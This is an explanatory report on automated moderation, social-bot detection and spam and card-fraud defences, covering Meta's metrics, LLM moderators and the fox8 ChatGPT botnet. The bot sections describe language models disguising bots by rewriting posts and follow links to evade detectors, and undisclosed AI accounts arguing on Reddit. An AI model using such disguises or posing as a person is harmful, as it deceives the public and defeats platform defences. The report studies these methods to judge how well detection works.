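Platforms and their critics have used three measures of success that sound alike but can differ widely. The *proactive rate* is the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them. *Prevalence* is the share of views that go to violating posts. The *removal share* is the share of violating posts that the platform takes down, and it is the closest of the three to a detector's true positive rate.

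Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. The platform removes 50, of which software found 48 and users reported two. It removes all 50 before anyone else sees them, while the other 950 get 100 views each. Across the whole platform, users view posts 190 million times.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 48 of 50 removed posts | 96% |
| Removal share | 50 of 1,000 hateful posts | 5% |
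| Prevalence | 95,000 of 190 million views | 0.05% |

All three figures describe the same platform, on which 95% of the hateful posts remain. The proactive rate can improve while moderation gets worse. If the platform stopped acting on user reports, it would remove only 48 posts, but its proactive rate would rise to 100%. Prevalence can fall even if the platform removes no more posts. If it showed the remaining posts to half as many people, prevalence would drop to about 0.025%.

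None of these measures shows how many posts were removed by mistake. A platform that deleted every post containing a certain slur would remove more hate speech, but also posts by people quoting the slur to complain about it. To judge an automated moderator, an outsider needs to know both the share of hate speech it removes and the share of its removals that are wrong. The first is hard to measure because platforms must estimate how many violating posts they missed, usually by having people check a random sample.

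The difference between the measures already mattered at the 2018 hearing. Zuckerberg's main success story was that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. This was a proactive rate, but Scientific American reported it as the share of the two groups' propaganda that Facebook's software found and deleted. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, disputed the claim the same day because it still regularly found extremist content on the site. Zuckerberg and the project could both have been right, because a proactive rate does not count the propaganda that Facebook missed.

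### Facebook's rates and its employees' estimates

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017, when the company began reporting it, according to Meta's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). By October 2021 it was over 97%, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) by Guy Rosen, who was the executive in charge of the company's work against abuse.

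Internal documents gave a very different impression. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, copied tens of thousands of pages of them before leaving in 2021, and her lawyers used them in complaints to the US financial regulator. The Wall Street Journal also reported on internal documents, and Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reproduces the opening of the Journal's article. The best-known estimates do not all count the same thing.

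| Internal source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer, mid-2019 | 2% | Share of hate speech views that came from posts automated systems removed |
| Another team, March 2021 | 3–5% | The same |
| Document in Haugen's complaint | Under 5% | Share of all hate speech posted that Facebook deleted |

The engineer's note also appears in Haugen's complaint, where he describes the 2% as the share of hate speech that Facebook acted against, without mentioning views (CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*). A share of views is an awkward measure of removal, because a post that software deletes immediately has no views unless the analyst estimates how many it would have had. The first two estimates also cover only automated removals, while the proactive rate includes posts that software found and a person then removed, but the third estimate covers all deletions, and its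 writer called it optimistic. The most natural reading of the documents is therefore that Facebook removed a few per cent of hate speech, and the published 97% does not contradict this.

The engineer thought that without a major change in strategy, Facebook would struggle to raise his figure above 10–20% in the short to medium term. He wrote that the company "possibly never will have a model that captures even a majority of integrity harms". Facebook's software failed at some basic tasks, such as consistently recognising videos that people had filmed while shooting others, and at one point it confused cockfights with car crashes.

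Fox Business adds that in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes raised the proactive rate, just as ignoring user reports does in the example above. Some of the rise towards 97% therefore came from less human reporting and review, though the documents do not show how much.

Facebook replied that its critics were using the wrong measure. Rosen said that prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech, shows what the company misses, while the proactive rate does not. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or five in every 10,000 views, and had fallen by almost half over three quarters. Facebook deleted posts automatically only when its software rated them very likely to be hate speech, to avoid removing posts that described or condemned it. It showed less certain cases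 to fewer users or sent them to reviewers, so the number of removals understated what the software did.

This is a good answer to how much hate speech users see. A hateful post that reaches nobody does little harm, and a platform that cares about false positives should limit a doubtful post's reach before deleting it. But the answer doesn't show that the software understood nuance, which was the subject of the 2018 forecast. In another post, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) credited the fall in prevalence to better technology and changes in Facebook's news feed. He promised that the accounting firm EY would audit the figures. Such an audit can confirm that a company has calculated its figures correctly, but not that it has defined hate speech correctly.

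A low average can also hide a large number of hateful posts. In November 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against hatred, estimated that Facebook's daily users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says*). At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who views 200 posts a day would see a hateful one about every ten days if everyone saw the same share.

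Facebook's software for detecting hate speech was much weaker in some languages than in others. According to one internal document in Haugen's complaints, Facebook had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers, so it never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in India. Another called the rate of action against hate speech in Afghanistan "worryingly low". Zuckerberg had told Congress that hate speech was hard to moderate without people who spoke the local language, while United Nations investigators were accusing Facebook of facilitating violence in Myanmar. Three years after his testimony, worldwide prevalence could still fall without any improvement for users in a poorly covered language.

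### Known images and terrorist propaganda

Automated moderation works much better when software only has to recognise material a person has already judged. Platforms use the fingerprinting described earlier to find copies of known child-abuse images. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009. These images are illegal regardless of who posts them or why, so the platform doesn't have to judge the context.

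Hate speech lacks both advantages. People can express the same hatred in endless new sentences, and the same sentence can be an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends. Terrorist propaganda falls in between. An official Islamic State video is easy to match once a platform has a copy, but a journalist or human-rights investigator may have a good reason to post it. Douek notes that Facebook's systems had removed posts by civilians and activists that could have been evidence of war crimes.

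Matching also cannot recognise an image that nobody has seen before. Generative AI makes this limit worse, because someone with an image or video generator can make new abusive material faster than people can add it to a database. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, cites Futurism's earlier findings that Meta had left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. The success of matching with known images is therefore a poor guide to how well platforms will handle new ones.

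### YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025

When the pandemic led YouTube to send many reviewers home in March 2020, it let its software remove more videos without human review and warned that mistakes would increase. From April to June it removed 11.4 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of these removals, and YouTube reversed about half of those. From January to March, uploaders had filed far fewer appeals, and YouTube had reversed only a quarter of the removals they contested. In September 2020 it told the Financial Times that it was giving more of the work back to people.

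YouTube's figures cover every kind of violation, not just hate speech. Successful appeals amounted to about 1.4% of removals, but this is a minimum for the error rate because most people never appeal. YouTube had also chosen to remove too much rather than too little in sensitive areas such as violent extremism, so the episode is weak evidence about the best that software could do in 2020. It does show that YouTube didn't consider the cheaper system good enough, despite the financial incentive to keep it.

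In January 2025, Meta announced that it had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. That would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. Meta said it would keep searching automatically for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but would now wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. The list of automatic searches did not include hate speech. On the same day, Meta loosened its rules on hateful content, so some posts it would once have removed no longer counted as violations.

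In one respect this reversed the progress Facebook had advertised since 2017, when it set out to find hate speech before users reported it. Nearly seven years after Zuckerberg's testimony, Meta judged that broad automated searches caused too many errors to be worth continuing. But Meta also had non-technical reasons. A report from public radio station WYSU (2025) links the changes to a new emphasis on less restricted speech and to Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with President Trump. A company with different priorities might have accepted the same error rate, or reduced it by deleting only the clearest cases.

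Meta's error rate is the share of removals that were wrong, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech the software missed. Meta also gave a single figure for all kinds of removal, though software probably makes more mistakes with insults than with drug sales.

### Language models as moderators

Moderation software used to consist mainly of classifiers. When a platform changed a rule, its staff had to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A large language model can instead check a post against the written rule, so staff can change the rule by editing a paragraph. They can also ask the model to explain a decision, although the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

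In August 2023, OpenAI promoted GPT-4 as a tool for content moderation. In its method, policy experts label a small set of examples, compare their labels with the model's, and rewrite the policy wherever a disagreement reveals unclear wording. OpenAI claimed that this could cut the time needed to develop a new policy from months to hours. Classifiers struggle to keep up with slang and coded insults, which change constantly, so faster policy updates would help. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 labelled posts about as well as people with light training, but that experienced moderators did better than both, and it recommended that people stay involved.

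By March 2026 Meta planned to rely much more on automated moderation and to use fewer outside moderators from contractors such as Accenture, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) promised to introduce the new systems only where they consistently outperformed its current methods, and to leave the most serious decisions, such as appeals against account closures, to people. It reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

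None of the test results in Meta's announcement concerns hate speech. Scams and solicitation have a recognisable purpose, such as getting a password or selling sex, and the offender usually has to repeat the same approach with many people. Success against them is therefore only limited evidence that a model can detect insults and irony. The wider language coverage matters more for hate speech, given the missing Hindi and Bengali classifiers, but a model that can read a language may still miss local slurs.

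In June 2026, Meta said AI already carried out 50% of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes the 90% differently, with very different consequences for moderators' jobs. It reports that Meta wants language models to handle more than 90% of the review requests that used to go to people, and only for some types of content.

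Meta defends the change by saying that in its tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. If this holds, it is a useful but small improvement, and its value depends on how often the human reviewers were wrong, which Meta did not report with the claim. An average across all its rules could also hide worse results on hate speech or in less common languages.

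The test also needs someone more reliable than an ordinary reviewer to decide which answer is correct when a model and a reviewer disagree, because the models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers. In *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, heise online reports that Meta has told staff to replace Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, with its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model may not apply to its successor.

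Some Meta employees think the systems are not ready. In November 2026 they told The Guardian that the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. They described "skeleton teams" that had lost a third to a half of their staff, and according to Harrison Dupré they said users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. If fewer people can reach someone who will reverse a bad decision, the number of decisions reversed on appeal may fall even as errors rise.

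The employees gave no error rate. The closest to an outside count is from the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous monthly rate (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)). The rise is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the error rate, because the count depends on who contacts the group and doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones or software's decisions from people's.

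Other platforms are following a similar course. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), TikTok announced plans in July 2026 to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, most of them in the teams that deal with abuse, as it adopts newer technology. TikTok may also outsource some of the work, so the cuts don't show how many decisions software has taken over or how well it makes them.

Zuckerberg's forecast has probably come true in its most literal sense, since Meta has AI tools that can follow some linguistic nuances. These tools are very likely more accurate than those of 2018. But a platform that wanted to rely on them against large volumes of machine-written abuse would need to know how much hate speech they find and how many innocent posts they remove in each language. Meta's claims of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations include neither figure.

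## Detecting social bots that write with language models

Moderation software checks what a post contains, but an acceptable post can still mislead people if a thousand fake accounts repeat it. A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. Many are harmless, such as those that share news or disaster warnings. Others pose as people to sell something, inflate a politician's following or make an opinion look popular. Computer scientists have been building detectors for social bots since 2010. These detectors relied partly on clumsy writing, a clue that language models have removed.

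### What bot detectors use

Detectors use four kinds of evidence about an account: its profile, including its age, description and number of followers; how often and at what times it posts; which accounts it follows, replies to and reposts; and the text of its posts. A detector that uses only one of these is easier to fool.

The best-known tool is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It used more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account and had handled over a million requests by early 2016, according to Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*. The early versions passed these features to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each classified the account as a bot or a human. An account's score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, explain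 that many users misread a score of 80% as an 80% chance that the account was a bot, so later versions showed a scale from zero to five. On its makers' own data, Botometer had an AUC of up to 0.94.

Bots changed as detectors improved. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, describes three waves. Until about 2011, most bots had sparse profiles, few connections and obvious signs of automation. The next wave had detailed profiles and followed one another to look popular. From 2016, bots appeared with stolen names and photographs, many real followers, and a few malicious posts scattered among neutral ones. A classifier built for the second wave worked well on that wave but failed on the third. In one set of experiments, platforms had removed 60% of older bots but 5% of newer ones, and experienced social media users recognised 91% of the older bots but 24% of the newer ones.

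Cresci blames part of this on timing. Researchers usually start work on a new detector after they notice a new kind of bot, so the bot's operators are free to act until the detector is ready. He hoped researchers could shorten the delay by simulating future bots and training detectors on them, but in 2020 that work had barely begun.

### False positives and flawed benchmarks

Social scientists widely used Botometer to estimate how many bots took part in elections and other debates. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, checked Botometer version 3 on 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Many were easy cases: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots, most of which described themselves as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then weighted the results to match a platform on which 15% of accounts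 are bots, and used a strict cut-off from an earlier study.

At that cut-off, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to people. The 15% figure came from a 2017 study by Botometer's makers, so the calculation relies on an estimate from the tool being tested. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) report in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that Twitter claimed bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from. The second row below applies the same error rates to that lower figure.

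| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 3,000 | About 2,100 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | About 2,300 | 30% |

Botometer did worse with German politicians. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined them with the self-described bots, only 24% of the accounts it flagged were bots, even at the 15% base rate. Botometer's makers replied that some of the politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected the 27 politicians the tool had wrongly flagged and found possible automation in one, who copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Scores also changed enough from day to day that 27% of the self-described bots were above the cut-off on some days and below it on others. Version 4 performed better overall, though Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought it still had too little training data in languages other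 than English.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none. They were looking for automated accounts that malicious people run to manipulate public opinion, so harmless automated accounts would not have counted. Even so, the result undermines studies that treated Botometer's flags as a count of political manipulators.

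Hays and colleagues found a reason why detectors could score so well in the laboratory. On one popular dataset, they separated bots from people with 98% accuracy by asking a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the account had used the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word. On another dataset, TwiBot-20, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best published detector.

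To test whether such shortcuts work on other accounts, Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each in turn. They averaged the accuracy on bots and on people, so guessing would score 50%. On six of the ten datasets, the classifiers scored between 52% and 57%. They did well mainly where the left-out dataset shared accounts or collection methods with the others. The classifiers used only a few simple counts, such as followers and tweets, and a detector with more information might have scored higher, though it would still have been trained on the same unrepresentative accounts.

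### The fox8 botnet

All of these weaknesses predate ChatGPT. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) studied one of the first large groups of bots known to have used it. ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock reply in which it calls itself an AI language model, and careless operators let their bots post these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about three-quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

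Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, which copied articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install software. Yang and Menczer collected every account that linked to any of the three, 1,140 in all, and named the group the fox8 botnet after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies, followed one another, and mixed original posts, replies and reposts.

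Botometer gave nearly all of the fox8 accounts human-like scores, so with a threshold at the midpoint of its scale, it caught almost none of them. Its makers, who include Yang and Menczer, had trained it before ChatGPT's release. The text detector GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets in which the bots identified themselves as AI.

OpenAI's text classifier, which the company withdrew later that year, seemed more promising. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and compared the 1,140 bots with 1,140 people. With the best cut-off, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.84 out of 1. The same cut-off then flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. When Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few looked suspicious. Many belonged to people who had posted one or two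 very short tweets, and "amen" alone scored above the cut-off.

Text detectors have improved a lot since 2023, but a tweet is still much shorter than the passages on which they do well. The study also covers only one botnet, whose operator was careless. Filtering out refusals is trivial, so the search would have missed a more careful operator's accounts.

### Language models on both sides

Language models can also help detect bots. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge accounts, with a separate version for each kind of evidence, and combined their verdicts by vote. With 1,000 labelled examples, the best combination, which used ChatGPT, had an F1 score of 0.92 on TwiBot-20, against 0.89 for the best earlier detector. On a newer dataset, TwiBot-22, the scores were 0.79 and 0.73. Some of the earlier detectors were trained on hundreds of thousands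 of examples, so needing only 1,000 is an advantage when new bots keep appearing and labelling is slow.

Feng and colleagues then had language models disguise the bots in TwiBot-20 by rewriting their posts, changing which accounts they followed, or both. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors before and after.

| Detector | Before | Lowest after disguise | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
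| BotPercent | 76% | 65% | 10.9% |
| BotRGCN, which uses network links | 74% | 57% | 7.7% |
| ChatGPT combination | 90% | 85% | 2.3% |

The ChatGPT combination held up well, which suggests that defenders who adopt language models can keep pace with attackers who do the same. But this evidence is limited because the disguises left profile data unchanged, as operators can't easily alter an account's age or follower count. Hays and colleagues had shown that a single piece of profile data can reveal a lot about which accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so a detector could have stayed accurate on this dataset without recognizing the disguises.

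The second is the false positive rate. The combination's published scores imply that it flagged roughly a fifth of the human accounts before any bots were disguised. On a platform where 5% of accounts are bots, only about 20% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. Feng and colleagues recommend using such detectors only for initial screening, with people making the final decisions. The accounts in their experiment date from 2022 or earlier, so it tested bots from before ChatGPT with a disguise added later.

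### Looking for groups instead of single accounts

One person may run hundreds of bots, and even if each one seems natural, they have to work together to make a website or an opinion look popular. Some detectors therefore compare accounts, an approach that doesn't depend on how well the bots write. One method that Cresci describes turns each account's actions into a string of letters, with one letter for a tweet, another for a reply and so on, then looks for accounts whose strings share unusually long sequences. Other methods look for accounts that repost the same things at the same times or form a dense cluster of mutual followers.

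The method works because accounts are unlikely to share several of the same obscure links by coincidence. Suppose an account has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing each of three obscure links in a given week. If those choices were independent, only one account in a billion would share all three, so a few dozen accounts that did would stand out. But people's choices aren't independent. Fans of a band or volunteers for a party may share the same links within minutes because somebody asked them to, and Cresci warns that such groups can look automated. Small or loosely coordinated groups of bots may also leave too little evidence to detect.

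Each account in the fox8 botnet followed about 13 others in it, with much less variation than among ordinary users. Any two of the accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group interested in AI. Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination patterns could expose the botnet. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had selected the accounts for sharing links to the same sites and did not test a group detector on a mixture of these bots and ordinary users. The pattern of mutual following is more convincing, because they did not use it to select the accounts.

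Bots can disguise their network links too. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, changing only which accounts the bots followed cut one detector's F1 score by 29.6%, the largest fall for any detector. That detector judged accounts one at a time by their connections, so the result doesn't show how a group detector would have performed. An operator can also make a whole botnet less coordinated by spreading out its posts and varying its links, but this makes it less useful for amplifying anything. A better language model doesn't remove this trade-off, which is the main reason to expect more from group detection than from analysing text.

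The trade-off matters less to someone who wants to persuade people one at a time. In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had told them they had been posting there through undisclosed AI accounts. An account that argues with strangers under separate posts doesn't need to share links with other bots or boost their posts, so a group detector has little to find. Yang and Menczer expected future bots to decide for themselves what to read and how to respond, which would also make their behaviour less uniform than fox8's.

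### The loss of data at X

Group detection needs data on many accounts, and in 2023 outside researchers lost their main supply. Twitter, now X, announced that it would end free access to its API, the channel through which software requests data, on 9 February, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. Nieman Lab put the price of the new large-scale access at $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Researchers could previously get a tenth of all tweets cheaply. The most expensive new plan offered 80% fewer tweets than that for about 400 times the price.

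A survey later that year found that researchers had cancelled, halted or moved more than 100 projects (Columbia Journalism Review, *What happened to academic research on Twitter?*, 2023). Botometer could no longer collect data on an account when a user asked about it. Its replacement, Botometer X, returns stored scores based on data from before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from OSoMe, the Indiana research group that runs it. An account opened in 2024 has no stored score. Users can still calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves (Indiana University, *Botometer Pro Api*), but most can't get that data.

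Better algorithms would not have prevented this loss of access. It made Botometer's failure on fox8 much harder to fix, but did not cause it, because the tool still had data at the time. Yang and Menczer wanted to train new detectors on more bots from the wild, and warned that the loss of free access might make such bots impossible to find. Feng and colleagues cited the same loss as their reason for testing only older accounts. X can still study its own users, but platforms keep their detection methods secret and may have reasons to understate the number of bots, as Hays and colleagues point out. Outsiders therefore have little way of checking whether a platform's defences have kept pace.

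The European Union has tried to restore access through its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to share data with researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission found that X had broken this rule, among others. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that X had stopped researchers from collecting public data independently and made its official procedure hard to use. X had 90 working days to fix this. By the time of the decision, researchers had gone almost three years without affordable access, while language models improved greatly.

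### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Because bots are so hard to recognise from their behaviour, platforms are turning to checks on the person behind the account. These could require an identity document or other evidence that the user is a real person without an existing account. Their value depends on how strict they are. X's blue tick marks an account as "verified", but anyone can buy one without X meaningfully checking who they are, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission ruled that this deceives users. It also makes verification less useful for detecting bots, though it was the one fact that correctly classified most accounts in TwiBot-20.

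Strict identity checks would make large botnets much more expensive. If each person could have only one account, the operator of fox8 would have needed 1,140 people willing to lend or sell their identities. Strict checks would do less against a small operation like the one on Reddit, where each researcher could have verified an account in their own name and then let a language model write the posts. They would also force people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, to trust the platform or an outside company with their identity.

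Yang and Menczer mention a narrower option, in which a platform asks an account to prove that its content is genuine only when that content is about to reach a large audience. Most users would never face the check. A botnet could still post but would struggle to reach many people. The platform would still need a way to tell whether the person who passed the check had also written the post.

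## Spam filtering and card-fraud control, which largely kept pace

Spammers and card thieves, like the operators of social bots, change their methods when a defence starts to work. Email providers and banks have still kept most of the damage under control for about two decades. Some of the fraud has moved to payments that these defences were not built to cover, so they have been less successful than the best-known figures suggest.

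### Bill Gates's two-year forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*, he described three ways to make bulk email harder to send. The sender could solve a puzzle that only a person can do. The sender's computer could do a calculation that is quick for a few messages but impractically slow for millions. Or recipients could set a price for email from strangers and collect it only if the message was spam. Gates expected the payment method to win in the long run.

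In Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, a Microsoft spokesman made the weaker claim that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and be "almost an afterthought". Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) pointed out that in November 2004, ten months after his first prediction, Gates again said he hoped to have the problem under control within two years, which moved his deadline back by ten months.

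In *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, published when the original two years were up, the head of technology at one email-security company told CRN that anyone who logged in to their inbox could see that Gates had been wrong. The amount of spam was still growing. The filtering company Brightmail had put it at about 60% of email in early 2004, and Microsoft later reported 97%, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. The two companies may have counted differently, but spam had clearly not been stopped at the sending end.

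Readers noticed much less spam, though. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* observed that people with modern filters had largely escaped the effects, and that whether Gates had kept his promise depended on what "solved" meant. He had set a date but had not said how success would be measured. The spokesman's version of the promise roughly came true, though later than promised and mostly through other methods. Verifying senders' identities, which Gates had also hoped for, became a normal part of email, but puzzles and payments did not.

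### How mail providers stop spam

A receiving mail server first considers where a message came from. Organisations that run block lists set up spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, and list the computers that send mail to them. One such list held four to six million internet addresses at a time in 2008, according to *Spamalytics* (Kanich et al., 2008). Mail providers also keep their own count of how much spam each sender has sent.

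Reputation is useful only if senders can't borrow someone else's, and email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now work together to prevent this:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its email.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
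- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner tells receivers what to do with a message if neither check confirms the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. They can deliver it, put it in the junk folder or reject it.

A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three checks. Like a signed origin record on an image, authentication identifies the sender but does not show that the sender is honest. But a new domain has not yet built a good reputation, so receivers can treat it with suspicion.

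Next, a filter examines the content, using what it has learned from messages that users reported as spam or moved out of the junk folder. Suppose that half of incoming email is spam, and that a phrase appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of other email. A message that contains the phrase is then 50 times as likely to be spam as not. A real filter combines many such clues, including the links in the message. A large provider may receive the same message in millions of mailboxes, so reports from the first few readers can protect the rest. Those reports also give the filter a constant supply of new labeled examples, whereas makers of deepfake detectors have to collect and label their own.

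Finally, providers limit how many messages a new or suspicious account can send, and receiving servers slow down or refuse unfamiliar senders. This forces spammers to spread their messages over many accounts or infected computers. None of these layers has to be perfect. If block lists stop three messages in four and the content filter catches 99% of the rest, only one in 400 reaches an inbox.

### Why a small rise in blocking matters

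Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a large network of infected computers, to measure how often spam leads to a sale. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's controllers to the computers sending the spam, and changed the links in those orders so that anyone who clicked went to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. The table shows the results for the 26-day pharmacy campaign in March and April 2008.

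| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one would-be buyer for every 12.4 million messages. Kanich and colleagues counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale, so the number of people who would have paid may be lower.

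The researchers couldn't count how many messages reached inboxes, but they added test accounts to Storm's address lists. About one message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through one in 760. They warn against ranking the providers on a single campaign. Still, if every provider had matched Gmail, fewer than 24,000 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox, and almost half of those would have had to produce a visit to account for the recorded visits. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters or had opened their junk folders.

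Such tiny response rates could still support a business. Buytaert, in *Spamalytics: how spammers make money*, cites a BBC report on the study that puts the annual revenue of big spam networks at more than $3.5 million. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studied the trade, put direct costs at 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs at 12.8%, leaving 16.3% as profit.

To see how better filtering affects a margin like that, suppose a spammer sends a billion messages and filters block 99% of them. One in 100,000 delivered messages leads to a $100 sale, and the costs match Savage's percentages. Some costs fall when sales fall, such as the commissions of 25–60% that sellers paid to the spammers who found their customers, but others, such as the cost of sending the messages, do not. The last two columns cover the two extremes, in which either all costs fall with sales or none do.

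| Share blocked | Revenue | Profit if all costs are fixed | Profit if direct costs fall with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | $10,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 99.2% | $8,000 | −$400 | $1,100 |
| 99.6% | $4,000 | −$4,400 | −$100 |

The spammer loses money once filters block an extra 0.2% to 0.6% of messages sent, because that cuts the number of delivered messages by 20% to 60%, and only delivered messages earn anything.

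Spammers can respond by sending more. Against a filter that catches 99.6% of spam, a spammer would need to send 2.5 times as many messages to sell as much as before. This may partly explain how spam's share of email could keep rising while readers saw less of it. Block lists and sending limits make the extra volume riskier, since each additional message may expose another infected computer.

Like filtering, cutting off card payments can make spam unprofitable. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed three months of spam through every service it depended on, from domain names to delivery, and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software on sale. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) gives the number as three and adds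 that spammers rarely changed banks. A spammer can replace a blocked domain cheaply, but finding another bank that will accept card payments for counterfeit watches is much harder. Savage recommended targeting whatever costs the spammer most to replace.

### How banks protect cards

When somebody pays by card, the bank's software estimates the risk of fraud before the bank approves the payment. It compares the amount, shop, place and device with the customer's habits and with known patterns of fraud. Very few payments are fraudulent. In 2024, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments on cards issued in the European Economic Area were, or 0.015%, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

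Suppose a bank's software catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags one genuine payment in 1,000. In a million payments that include 150 frauds, it would catch 135 frauds and flag about 1,000 genuine payments, so only 12% of its flags would be right. That accuracy is good enough for a bank, which can ask the customer to confirm a flagged payment, but it would be useless as evidence against a student. The customer can soon say whether the payment was genuine, and also reports frauds that the software missed.

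According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, card companies stopped £1.33 billion of attempted fraud in 2025 and lost £595 million. So they stopped 69% by value, up from 61% in 2016. These figures come from the industry itself and don't show how many genuine payments it turned away.

Chip cards solved a narrower problem, the copying of cards. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies it with a hidden reader can make a working duplicate. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card and uses it to produce a different code for each payment, so copying one code doesn't help with the next.

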